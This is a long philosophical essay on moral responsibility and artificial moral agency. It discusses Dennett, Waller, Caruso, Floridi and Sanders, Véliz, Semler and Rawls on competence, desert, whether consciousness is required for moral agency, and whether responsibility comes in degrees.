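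Clatterbuck raises a more difficult question about language. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only about six million years ago, and Dennett credits words with much of the difference between them. But people may have needed to grasp abstract relations before they could learn words for them. If they did, some comprehension came before language, and other animals might have it too. If they didn't, it is hard to see how words could have given them that comprehension, since dogs and bonobos can spend their lives among people who talk and still not get from words what children get.

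Dennett replies that people learn to use words before they understand them, and that understanding grows out of the practice. This is plausible for infants, who babble and copy long before they can explain what they mean. He offers only a sketch of why our ancestors alone acquired language, suggesting that "maybe" something in their social life favoured labels with many uses over simple alarm calls. His claim that comprehension comes by degrees is therefore better supported than his claim that only human beings have full comprehension.

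### Growing into responsibility

A creature can be very competent without being responsible for anything. Dennett connected competence with responsibility in his books on free will, especially *Elbow Room* (1984), *Freedom Evolves* (2003) and *Just Deserts* (2021), a debate with the American philosopher Gregg Caruso.

Dennett starts with self-control. To control something is to keep track of what it does and adjust one's interventions accordingly. Someone with a radio transmitter controls a model plane, but the wind blowing it about does not. In *Just Deserts*, he says that our past does not control us either, because it cannot monitor what we do now. Adults control themselves by noticing what they are doing and changing it in response to reasons, including reasons that other people give them. We don't try to reason with bears or babies, because they can't respond in this way.

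Children gain this ability partly because adults treat them as if they already had it. A mother asks her toddler why he ran his cart into a woman's knees, although he probably can't say. After hundreds of such questions he starts to have answers, and later he asks himself the question before he acts. Strawson also saw that parents change their attitude gradually, but Dennett puts more weight on how holding children responsible slightly too early helps to make them responsible. He told Reason magazine that parents eventually have to let go and tell the child, in effect, "You are your own authority now."

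Blaming a child who isn't quite ready for it is somewhat unfair, but it seems defensible because the blame is mild and the child benefits from it. This defence would not justify sending a child to prison early so that he could learn from the experience, because prison is too harsh. The method also requires a learner who can come to understand being asked why he did something, so asking a dog why it jumped does not make it responsible.

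People who complete this upbringing properly join what Dennett calls the Moral Agents Club. Why Evolution Is True's *Short take on a book* (2021) says members respond to reason and to guidance from other responsible people. They can make promises that others will rely on and they enjoy political freedom, and in return they accept that others will hold them to account. Skeptic summarises Dennett's view as saying that we are responsible for staying responsible, though not for becoming so. We can therefore blame a man for getting drunk or for letting a swindler fool him.

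This is also Dennett's answer to regress arguments like Galen Strawson's. In *Freedom Evolves*, he borrows a puzzle from David Sanford that seems to show there have never been any mammals, because every mammal has a mammal for a mother and there have been only finitely many mammals. Dennett replies that mammals evolved so gradually that there was no first one. Similarly, a responsible adult can develop from an infant who was responsible for nothing, without ever making a first choice that created her own character.

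The comparison with mammals works well for self-control, which clearly develops gradually, but less well for desert. We can say what makes an animal a mammal, such as having hair and producing milk, whatever its ancestors were like. But a gradual process does not by itself explain how an infant could grow into someone who *deserves* to suffer for what she does.

### What is a fact and what is a decision

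Dennett's route from competence to blame has three steps.

1. Agents differ by degrees in how well they can control themselves and respond to reasons.
2. A society draws a line, and treats everyone above it as eligible for praise and blame.
3. How much blame an eligible person gets for an act varies with what that person could notice, understand and control at the time.

The first step is factual. Psychologists can test how well children of different ages resist temptation or foresee results. The second step is a decision, as Dennett says in his review of a book by the philosopher Bruce Waller, *Dennett Review of "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012). He writes that if Jan is morally responsible and Fran is not, this is a fact, but a "political fact", like the fact that somebody hit a home run. Most places in the United States do not let people drive until they are sixteen. Some fifteen-year-olds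 would drive better than some adults, but the rule, by design, makes no exception for them, and Dennett thinks the rule is fair.

The facts rule out some places to draw the line but don't determine exactly where it should go, as with Dennett's passing grade for persons. A driving age of six would be a mistake, and so would holding toddlers criminally responsible.

The third step combines facts and decisions. Whether a man was too exhausted to notice someone on the steps is a fact about him, but people have to decide how much his exhaustion should reduce their blame. Dennett's statements seem to conflict. He told Reason that someone who can't notice what he is doing, or what it implies, is less responsible than someone who can. In the review, however, he accepts that we don't bother to examine differences between people who are competent enough to be held responsible. We can reconcile these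 statements if society ignores small differences in general ability among such people but still considers serious obstacles to doing the right thing on a particular occasion.

The table applies the scheme to six cases. The chess program is of the conventional kind that Dennett discussed.

| | Kind of creature | What it can do | What it cannot do | Eligible for blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None of the four | Turn on the heating when the room is cold | Learn, or choose another temperature | No |
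| Bacterium | Darwinian | Swim towards food | Learn to avoid a new poison | No |
| Dog | Skinnerian, and to some extent Popperian | Learn from rewards and scolding, and anticipate some results | Ask whether it ought to have jumped | No, though training may work |
| Chess program | Popperian, but only on the board | Compare the results of a vast number of moves | Consider a moral reason to lose | No |
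| Child | Gregorian in the making | Follow rules, and begin to explain what she did | Reliably foresee results and resist impulses | Increasingly, and slightly ahead of her abilities |
| Adult | Gregorian | Weigh reasons, make promises and criticise his own aims | Notice everything that matters | Yes, unless he has an excuse or an exemption |

The order of the rows makes the scale look simpler than it is, and a profile of abilities would describe each agent more accurately than a single mark. A chess program looks much further ahead than a dog, but a dog can find its way round a house, recognise its owner and look after itself. In his 1986 lecture *The Moral First Aid Manual*, Dennett explains why looking further ahead would not be enough for moral decisions. A chess program can judge a move by working backwards from checkmate, but "there is no checkmate in life". Seven years after the accident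 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he thought nobody could yet say whether its effects had been good or bad on the whole. A responsible agent has to decide when to stop calculating, which is a different ability from calculating well.

### Waller on whether the line is fair

In *Against Moral Responsibility* (2011), Waller agrees with Dennett that people have a kind of free will that science does not threaten, but he denies that it makes anyone deserve blame or punishment. He repeatedly compares two people, one with a good upbringing and one without. The first may have learned to think problems through, while the second acts on his first idea. Both may meet Dennett's threshold for responsibility, but Waller thinks it unfair to blame the second for lacking abilities he never had the luck to develop.

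Waller accepts that people above a certain level of competence can take charge of their own lives and benefit from doing so. He calls this take-charge responsibility. But he objects that the benefits of letting people take charge do not show that they deserve to suffer when they choose badly.

Dennett does not try to show this. In his review, he offers take-charge responsibility, for the role of a morally competent citizen, as a replacement for the traditional idea, which he calls guilt in the eyes of God and is glad to give up. He compares the new idea to baseball, where a 350-foot hit may be a home run when a 348-foot hit is only a fly ball. Players accept this because they can discuss and change the rules. Waller had said that agreeing to play tennis in ten-pound boots would not make the match fair. Dennett replies that a game almost everybody agrees to play is probably about as fair as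 anyone could make it.

Clark, Dennett and Waller's *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012) gives two reasons why sport is a poor model here. Waller points out that someone who dislikes football can play backgammon instead, but the only way to leave society is to become a hermit. Tom Clark, who hosted the exchange, adds that sports teams start level each season, while advantages in life accumulate. The driving age is a weak example for a similar reason. A fifteen-year-old only has to wait a year, but someone whose poor self-control puts him just above the threshold for being held responsible may stay there all his life and keep getting into trouble.

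Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* that luck averages out in the long run, as in a marathon where some runners start a few yards behind others. Waller called this absurd. Dennett replies by imagining a population of 300 million in which early luck snowballs for only 3 million people and evens out for the other 99 per cent. He adds that schools, youth clubs and worried parents work to make something like this true. But Dennett invented these figures, so they show only that luck *could* average out.

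Dennett's challenge to describe a better system has more force. Waller recommends the no-blame approach of air traffic control, where people report mistakes because nobody will punish them. Dennett replies that this works because controllers who behave really badly can still lose their jobs or their freedom. He also warns that replacing punishment with treatment might leave offenders worse off, since a sentence ends on a fixed date, while treatment could go on until an official decides that it has worked. Waller admits that he has no alternative system, but he describes Dennett's position as the view that the present practice, once reformed, is "fair enough", which is not the same as fair. Even if nobody can think of a better system, that doesn't show that the people punished under this one deserve it.

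Dennett also cites an experiment by the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler in which students cheated more after reading a passage that denied free will. If giving up the idea of free will made people behave worse, that would be a reason to keep it. But this part of Dennett's case is now weak. Later attempts to repeat such findings have often failed, and Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2023) reviewed many experiments and found little evidence that weakening people's belief in free will changes how they behave.

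### Caruso on whether the line can ground desert

Caruso also accepts the first step. In *Just Deserts*, he calls the difference between adults who respond to reasons and people with severe mental illness "undeniable". But he denies that this difference gives anyone *basic* desert, meaning that a wrongdoer deserves blame just because he knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming him does any good. Our characters and the reasons that move us ultimately result from factors beyond our control, and he thinks this rules out basic desert.

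Dennett replies with the example of a broken promise. You promise me something, I rely on it, and you break your word without an excuse. I blame you for what you did, so my blame is backward-looking. Dennett thinks you deserve it, because responsible people know that others will hold them to account and have tacitly accepted this. If this doesn't count as basic desert, he sees that as a problem for the idea of basic desert. Caruso asks what Dennett can still mean by "desert", given that he rejects retribution.

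In his foreword to the book, Derk Pereboom suggests that judges might consider only what a defendant did, while society keeps the practice of punishment because it deters crime. The judges could then sensibly say that a thief deserves his sentence, just as a footballer deserves a penalty for a foul. But this kind of desert depends on the purpose of the practice. Pereboom also describes a murderer who has killed everyone else on a remote island, cannot reform, and will never meet anyone again. If he still deserves to suffer, his desert must be basic, since punishing him would do no good.

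Dennett discusses a similar case from Kant, who thought that a society about to dissolve should first execute its murderers. Dennett admits that it might be satisfying to see such villains suffer when the world is about to end, but he denies that anyone would have a duty to make them suffer and even suggests a duty to prevent it. This is consistent, because a line drawn by society can make a penalty deserved under rules that are worth having, but it can't make suffering deserved where the rules no longer serve a purpose.

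Caruso also uses a manipulation argument. According to *Just Deserts*, Philosophy Now's review of the book, he imagines neuroscientists who use an implant to make a woman, Elizabeth, kill Donald. She isn't responsible, and Caruso thinks we are all like her, because factors beyond our control shape everyone. Dennett answers that the neuroscientists control Elizabeth, whereas nobody controls us, and our past can't control us either. This is a real difference if the scientists are monitoring her and making adjustments. But in Pereboom's second case, nobody monitors Plum after programming him, and many people would still hesitate to blame him. Dennett must either give another reason why Plum isn't responsible or accept that he is.

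Some of this dispute is about words. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes that Dennett thinks the sceptic is denying something that could not exist. But the choice of words may affect how people treat offenders. An excerpt in Closer to Truth's *Just Deserts* argues that justice based on desert focuses on individuals and neglects the social causes of crime. Dennett thinks abandoning desert would be more dangerous, because parents who know the world will hold their children responsible have a strong reason to raise them well.

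### Minds built from parts that want nothing

Dennett's early account of the mind suggested that simple mechanical parts could add up to a person if organised correctly. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, partly changed his mind. He still thought a machine could replace a single neuron, but he now thought neurons differ from computer parts because they have to compete for energy and materials, and do better if they gain influence in the brain's networks. A computer supplies all its circuits with plenty of power, and its programs wait in an orderly queue for processing time.

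Dennett thought this might explain why people feel that a computer could never care about anything. In his view, the reason is that a computer has no risks or opportunities inside it, "so it doesn't have to care", not that it is made of silicon. In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, he still champions the idea that the brain is a computer, but says it is very different from any computer we are used to.

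*Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract on the later version of this idea in Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, tries to explain why the parts matter. A company still aims at profit after it replaces an employee, but a volunteer club's aims may change when members join or leave, because those aims come from what its members want. The abstract suggests that a real mind is more like the club, and that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is not such a mind.

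The comparison shows that some goals are made up of the goals of smaller parts, but it doesn't show that all real caring must be built this way. A neuron's need for energy seems to have little to do with a woman's concern for her neighbour. So Dennett's doubt is still a conjecture about what produces caring. If it is right, then besides having a narrow view of the world, the chess program in the table doesn't care about anything that happens to it.

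This would also affect responsibility, because membership of the Moral Agents Club depends on promises, and people trust promises partly because breaking one has bad consequences for whoever made it. In *What Can We Do?* (2019), Dennett compared robots to Superman and argued that they are too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Locking up a robot might not bother it, and dismantling it would hardly be a punishment if someone had saved a copy of its software.

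### Counterfeit people

By 2023, anyone could use an AI program to produce an imitation of a person that others might take for real. Dennett (2023), in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, called making such imitations an immoral act of vandalism and wanted the companies responsible held liable. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his claim that counterfeit people are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", able to destroy human freedom as well as economies. He wanted the law to forbid making them or passing them on, as it does with counterfeit money.

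The comparison with money fits Dennett's account of responsibility, because trust between members of the club depends on knowing that the other party can answer for a broken promise. A counterfeit person can make a promise, but nobody can hold it to account for breaking it. Dennett held the makers responsible rather than the imitations, much as Johnson does with other artefacts, although he was more willing than she was to imagine a future machine that could bear responsibility itself.

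Aether Mug's *What's the Deal With Counterfeit People?* quotes Dennett as saying it would be reassuring to know that executives and their technicians risked life in prison, and billions in restitution, for any harm done. Such a threat would give them a reason to be careful, but it would be hard to reconcile with the third step of his account if it applied equally to an executive who ignored warnings and to a technician who could not have known what the company would do with her work.

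## Whether a moral agent needs a mind, and whether it must be conscious

Dennett thought no machine of his time had enough control over its beliefs and desires to be responsible for anything. Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that a moral agent needs no beliefs or desires. They wanted a concept of moral agency that would cover programs, animals and organisations without anyone having to settle what goes on in their minds, and they called the result "mind-less morality".

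### Agents at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders attribute some of the disagreement about what counts as an agent to differences in how people describe things. They borrow the term "level of abstraction" from computer science for the set of features an observer takes into account. For example, a collector may say that a car has had only one owner, a mechanic that its engine isn't the original, and an economist that its spare parts are expensive. All three descriptions are accurate, and each leaves out what the others include. Similarly, Floridi and Sanders think the question "Is it an agent?" has no answer until we say which features we are looking at.

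Once we have chosen a level, a system is an agent if it passes three tests.

1. *Interactivity*: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
2. *Autonomy*: it can change its state without anything outside directly prompting the change.
3. *Adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

Autonomy in this sense requires far less than self-government, since a ticking clock has it. Adaptability is harder to achieve. One of their examples of an adaptable system is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. To make a move, the operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator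 removes a bead for each move it made. If it draws or wins, the operator adds more beads of the same colours. After enough games, the losing moves have disappeared.

Someone who watches a whole tournament, rather than a single game, can tell that Menace learns, so at the level of the tournament it is an agent. But someone who looks inside the boxes will see that the operator follows the same instructions throughout and that only the number of beads changes. At that level, Menace is not adaptive and so not an agent.

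| System | What the observer records | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Its position, wind speed and damage | Yes | Yes, since it can strengthen with no cause visible at this level | No |
| Thermostat | The room's temperature and whether the heating is on | Yes | No | No |
| Menace | The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Menace | Its boxes, beads and instructions | Yes | Yes | No |

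A hospital thermostat that also monitored how the patients were doing would still fail the last two tests. It would pass them if it could change state by itself and revise its own criteria for turning on the heating.

### Good and evil without blame

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil. They imagine watching two agents, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both record a patient's condition, make flexible decisions about her treatment and revise their procedures based on what has worked before. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program. Floridi and Sanders argue that someone who can't tell which is which should accept that both are moral agents.

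They use a threshold to judge whether an agent is good or evil. They combine the observed features into a single value, and people decide how high that value may go. An email filter might count as good as long as it misfiles no more than an agreed percentage of messages. The hospital thermostat would be good as long as the patients' actual well-being stayed close enough to the level people wanted.

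Floridi and Sanders reply to the objections that a program has no goals, no mental states and no freedom. They say that engineers can give it goals, and that we can't reliably observe mental states even in one another. They also say that a program is free in the sense that it could have acted differently if it had chosen differently.

They give more weight to the objection that blaming a program would be ridiculous. They agree, but distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for some good or evil if the agent is its source, and responsible for it if the agent is open to praise or blame. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child is the source of something good, although for the dog it was only a game. Oedipus was the source of something terrible when he killed his father and married his mother, but he had tried to avoid doing either.

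If a program does harm, we can repair it, disconnect it from the network or delete it without a backup. Floridi and Sanders don't regard repairing it as punishment, just as building up a river's banks isn't punishment for the river.

### Who chooses the level

A moral agent, in the sense used so far, can act for moral reasons and be held responsible by others. The comparison with a river shows that Floridi and Sanders' moral agents need not meet either condition. Accountability in their sense is close to causal responsibility for something that matters morally. The example of Oedipus obscures this because he is a responsible agent with an excuse, whereas an email filter could not have been blamed in the first place.

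In some cases, their threshold also measures something other than morality. They suggest that a version of Menace inside a commercial computer game would behave unethically if it kept losing after enough practice, because players might find it too easy and stop buying the game. That would make it a bad product in the way a blunt knife is a bad knife. The hospital camera also doesn't show that H and W have the same status. A silent film of someone treading on Strawson's hand might not show whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but the difference would matter a great deal to Strawson.

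The deeper problem is that somebody has to choose the level of abstraction. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, argue that such levels are useful for particular purposes but can't settle whether a computer is a moral agent. They think some levels are dangerous because they hide the people who make and run the system, and they want us to describe computers in ways that keep them tied to those people. Menace illustrates their worry, since it looks like an agent only to someone who can't see what its operator is doing. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) contrasts the user's view of a program with the designer's and asks whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

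Floridi and Sanders argue that some levels are better than others, because we can compare them by how informative they are and how much they explain. But this may count against them, since someone who looks inside Menace's boxes can explain everything the spectators see and more. They could borrow a reply from Dennett, who pointed out that a simpler description often predicts just as well with much less work. But a description that helps us predict Menace's moves may not help us decide whether to blame it.

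Even a storm can pass all three tests if we describe it at a poorly chosen level. Some hurricanes that move over cool water turn into another kind of storm, which draws its energy from differences in air temperature. An observer who recorded only wind speed and sea temperature would find that the storm used to weaken over cool water and now strengthens there. The storm would seem to have learned from experience, and it can certainly do harm. We should not conclude that it is evil, but we cannot explain why using only the three tests.

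In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) use the same tests but reach different results. They think a bacterium has basic agency because it adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive, but that current AI systems lack it because designers set their objectives in advance. We can still use Floridi and Sanders' account to find the program that needs repair when nobody is to blame, but not to determine which programs, if any, could deserve blame.

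### A mind that feels nothing

If we again require a moral agent to have beliefs, aims and reasoning, we still have to decide whether it must also feel anything. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its contents are available for memory, reasoning and other mental work. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that works exactly as a human being does but has only access consciousness. If it touched a hot stove, it would scream and pull its hand away without feeling any pain. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being could be a moral agent.

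Himma, an American philosopher, thinks not. He describes a standard view on which a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. To know right from wrong, the agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also notice when a principle is relevant and apply it correctly in plain cases, for example by seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone.

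Himma acknowledges that none of these conditions mentions consciousness, but he finds it reasonable to think that they all presuppose it. He argues more directly from accountability that praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can have conscious states like pride and shame, so it would be irrational to censure a computer that had none, however sophisticated it was. Robert Sparrow has made a similar point about punishing machines.

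This argument has some force, because an important purpose of blame is to make wrongdoers feel guilty. But a swindler who has never felt ashamed of anything is still to blame for what he does, and Dennett noted that a guilty mind in law requires no remorse. Himma could reply that the swindler feels other things, such as annoyance at being caught, but it is not obvious why being able to feel annoyed would make him a fitting target of blame. Himma would still need to explain how feeling is connected to the abilities that make someone responsible.

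Carissa Véliz tried to make that connection in *Moral Zombies* (2021). She argues that algorithms are moral zombies, which may behave as if they were making moral decisions but can be neither autonomous nor accountable because they feel nothing. Someone deciding whether to push a woman down some steps can imagine how much it would hurt her, which gives him a reason not to do it. Véliz thinks he needs only some sense of what pleasure and pain are, even if he has never broken a wrist himself. An algorithm has no such sense, so what we call its values are only items on a list with numbers attached. In her view, a thing that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

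### Four capacities without feeling

Semler (2025), whose doctoral thesis Véliz supervised, gives the most detailed reply in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She imagines that engineers have asked philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The robot can have any ability they like, but it can't be conscious. She argues that they could still succeed, at least in principle. She keeps the demanding conditions that Floridi and Sanders dropped, and asks whether each one requires felt experience. Some philosophers count corporations as moral agents, but she avoids relying on that example because corporations have conscious people as members.

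Semler accepts the standard theory of action that Johnson applied to computers, on which an action needs beliefs, desires and intentions behind it, but she argues that these states need not feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this when she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is no particular feeling of believing it. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and she may have no feeling of wanting it. If getting what one wants causes pleasure, then the pleasure is an effect of satisfying the desire and not the desire itself, which is a problem for philosophers who define desire by that pleasure.

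Kaitlyn and Thea, however, are conscious, which may be why we so readily say that they have beliefs and desires when they feel nothing in particular. John Searle held that an unconscious state can count as a belief only if it could in principle become conscious. If he was right, Kaitlyn's belief qualifies and the robot has no beliefs. But most leading theories of belief, including Dennett's, do not include this requirement, so Semler's argument is stronger.

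**Moral concepts.** A toddler can act but doesn't yet have concepts such as moral wrongness. On Semler's account, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Semler adds that a moral agent should be able to tell moral rules from conventions. The robot could not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. She thinks this knowledge would be enough for the robot to work out its obligations.

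Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares a person without them to a blind woman who has a device that tells her the colour of whatever she touches. She can say a tomato is red, but she misses the connection between colours and moods, because that connection depends on what the colours look like. Semler replies that the woman can learn that people find blue calming, and even why. It would be too strict to say she has no concept of red. This seems right, although it leaves open whether her concept is good enough for every purpose.

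Semler divides **responsiveness to moral reasons** into noticing what matters morally, treating it as a reason and adjusting one's decisions to it. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will hurt nobody. He has to notice that the short way would injure someone, count that against it and take the longer way. A robot could do the same if it had learned to recognise signs of injury and wanted to do what was right.

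Véliz objects that the robot would not feel the pull of these reasons. Semler answers that people usually respond to reasons through feeling, but that this may not be the only way. People sometimes do the right thing against their feelings, and fear or self-interest can make them decide badly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has claimed that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they can't become frightened or frustrated.

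Arkin's claim is about how well a weapon would behave, not whether it would act for moral reasons. But Fischer and Ravizza's account supports Semler, since it doesn't require reasons to feel like anything. Their condition that the mechanism must be the agent's own helps her less, because it requires the agent to believe, on good evidence, that others may fairly blame it. The robot could have good evidence for this only if it were true, and Véliz and Himma deny that it is.

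**Moral understanding.** Someone could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding it, so Semler also requires moral understanding, which she takes from Alison Hills's account of understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why lying to a friend is wrong can follow someone else's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and work out what to say about a similar case that is new to her. These abilities don't seem to require feeling.

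Some philosophers think moral understanding also requires empathy. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others are feeling, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. Psychopaths are said to have plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people are said to have the reverse. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may fail to be agents for some other reason, such as trouble governing their own conduct. The evidence fits all three explanations.

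### Whether a little experience is enough

People can understand experiences they have never had. Semler points out that a man who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that someone else is one. We can also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. Having had a related experience may not help much. If someone who has often been sad claimed to understand depression on that basis alone, a friend with depression could fairly object.

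These examples don't refute Véliz, because she never said that people must have felt the same thing as the person they might harm. Everyone in the examples has felt something. Somebody who has seen many shades of blue may be able to imagine one she has never seen, but it doesn't follow that a person blind from birth could imagine it too. Similarly, we may have first learned from our own pain why it matters whether an octopus suffers, even if we can't learn from it what the octopus feels.

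Semler admits that her examples have this limit and that her claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She answers that defenders of the consciousness requirement must explain why it isn't enough for an agent to know that pain is bad, and how having had a few headaches would help someone understand betrayal or unfairness.

The second question is a good one, because much of morality isn't about pain. Breaking a promise can be wrong even if the person who relied on it never finds out. But the burden of proof may not lie entirely with Semler's opponents. Every moral agent that we know of is or has been conscious, which gives them at least a modest reason to presume that a moral agent must be conscious.

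She also asks us to imagine a zombie that has harmed someone. It can explain why it acted and why this was wrong, and it offers to compensate the victim. She sees no reason its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. The example illustrates her view but can't prove it. By definition, a zombie says whatever a human would say, so it would sound as if it understood whether or not it did.

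### Motivation and caring

A being might understand morality perfectly and not care about it. Véliz thinks imagining the pleasure or pain we might cause moves us to act well. Semler replies that if only feelings could motivate us, people would always act for their own pleasure, a view most philosophers reject. People sometimes help others just because it is right. She also mentions Kantians, who hold that following the moral law should not depend on any feeling or desire.

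This reply overlooks that people can act from feeling without aiming to please themselves, as when a man sits up all night with a sick friend because he can't bear to see her suffer. Véliz can therefore reject egoism and still say that caring about others involves feeling. Kant only partly supports the reply. He denied that helping from sympathy has true moral worth, but in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he also wrote that a human being with no moral feeling at all would be "morally dead".

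Semler's better reply is that the robot could *want* other people to be well off. On a popular account, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and a being with no pleasures of its own might have more desires for other people's good than for its own. It is hard to say whether this amounts to caring. Dennett suspected that a computer doesn't care about anything because nothing inside it is ever at risk. If he was right, a robot might need something to lose before it could care, but that leaves open whether it would also have to feel the loss.

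### Jobs for which moral agency is not enough

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) says that some decisions require more than moral agency. She therefore rejects "Indifference", the view that if engineers built a moral agent that felt nothing, we should let it make any decision that an equally competent human being could make. Indifference might seem right because we have no reason to prefer one human doctor to another who is equally good at the job. Semler denies that rejecting it is just prejudice in favour of our own species.

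She says the imagined machine differs from human moral agents in two ways. Unlike humans, it is not a moral patient, and it would have at most something that works like emotions. These differences matter in relationships and in some forms of responsibility. For example, a woman deciding whether to end her father's treatment may want to talk to a doctor who knows what it is like to be afraid of losing someone. A machine could give her the same advice, but it could not share her fear and would not have to live with the memory of the decision.

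Formosa and colleagues also think that future systems might have a limited kind of moral agency without being conscious, and that these systems would not be moral patients. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Floridi and Sanders argued that an exception would have to be a supernatural being, like Aristotle's God, that acts on the world although nothing can act on it. If Semler is right, a machine could also be an exception, because it could wrong us even though we could not wrong it.

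Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), separates two kinds of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent can act wrongly, while a *responsible* moral agent can also be responsible for acting wrongly. This distinction keeps part of Floridi and Sanders' distinction between accountability and responsibility but is more demanding, because even her deontic agents must be capable of intentional action. A thermostat that lets a patient get dangerously cold would not have acted wrongly in her sense.

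### Where the two sides part

Semler and Véliz both think that a moral agent must understand moral reasons and respond to them, so both would deny that an email filter is a moral agent. They disagree about whether a being that has never felt anything could know enough about harm, and care enough about avoiding it, to act for moral reasons. Himma raises a separate issue, which is whether it would make sense to praise or blame such a being even if it could act for moral reasons.

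Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied people born unable to feel physical pain. These people judged others' pain from their faces about as well as anyone else, but tended to underestimate it when they watched videos of painful accidents that did not show the victim's reaction. This suggests that people can learn a good deal about pain without having felt it, but that experience helps when other clues are missing. The study can't settle the dispute about what someone must have felt to understand harm, because these people still feel grief, fear and disappointment, so they have the small amount of experience that Véliz requires.

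A machine that showed excellent moral judgement would not settle the question either. We have no agreed test for consciousness, so we could not be sure that the machine felt nothing. Even if we were sure, Véliz could say that it was imitating understanding, and Semler could say that judging so well counts as understanding. Repeated failure to build such a machine without giving it feelings would be more informative, because it would suggest that moral competence depends on feeling in practice, though not that it must.

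Experiments are even less able to settle whether such a machine could deserve blame, because the answer depends on what blame requires. Semler accepts that her argument won't persuade people who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, as P. F. Strawson did. R. Jay Wallace's account looks more favourable to her, but he asks whether it would be *fair* to hold someone to a moral demand. If the machine is not a moral patient, it is hard to see how anyone could treat it unfairly, even by blaming it for something it didn't do. Wallace would then have to say either that fairness matters only when we blame beings that can be wronged, or that we can properly blame only such beings.

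## Whether responsibility comes in degrees or starts at a threshold

The abilities that philosophers require of a moral agent nearly all come in degrees, whether or not feeling is among them. Some people notice moral reasons that others miss, and some find it easier to act on what they notice. It is tempting to conclude that responsibility comes in degrees too, but this could mean any of three things:

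- *Capacity* comes in degrees. One being can be better than another at recognising reasons and acting on them.
- *Being a responsible agent* comes in degrees. One being can be more of a responsible agent than another.
- *Blameworthiness* comes in degrees. One person can deserve more blame for an act than another does.

Almost everyone accepts that capacity and blameworthiness vary. They can also vary separately, since the man who pushed the woman down the steps deserves more blame than the man with the mattress, even if their abilities are the same. Philosophers disagree mainly about whether being a responsible agent also comes in degrees. Fischer and Ravizza treat it as all or nothing, and say that blameworthiness is what comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, agree that there is a minimum but think that people above it can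 still be more or less responsible.

### Equally inside the circle

A status can be all-or-nothing even if it rests on abilities that vary. Rawls (1999) argued this in *A Theory of Justice* to explain how people can be owed equal justice when no natural ability is equal in everyone. He based equality on what he called a range property, which a thing has if it falls anywhere within a certain range. For example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are closer to the centre. Rawls thought that, in the same way, everyone with a certain minimum capacity for a sense of justice has the same claim to justice. An exceptionally impartial person may make a better judge, but has no greater claim to basic liberties.

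Rawls was writing about what people are owed, but we could extend his idea to blame by saying that everyone above a minimum level of reasons-responsiveness is a responsible agent, and equally so. Rawls thought that a potential capacity is enough, so that infants have the full protection of justice. Even if he was right about justice, an infant's potential can't make it blameworthy for pulling someone's hair.

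The circle also doesn't show that responsibility is a range property. Andersson describes similar objections to Rawls in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*. Richard Arneson objects that Rawls gives no plausible reason for ignoring differences above the minimum. Thomas Christiano argues that if a capacity gives people their status because it is valuable, more of it should be more valuable. Andersson replies that Rawls was concerned only with fair terms for people who cooperate, so what matters is whether someone is able to take part.

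A similar reply seems promising for blame. A court can question both a witness who speaks fluent English and one who speaks it haltingly, but it should make allowances for the second witness's mistakes. Similarly, anyone who can understand and answer a moral demand can take part in blaming and being blamed, and being better at this doesn't make a person more of a participant. We may still have to make allowances for someone who finds it hard.

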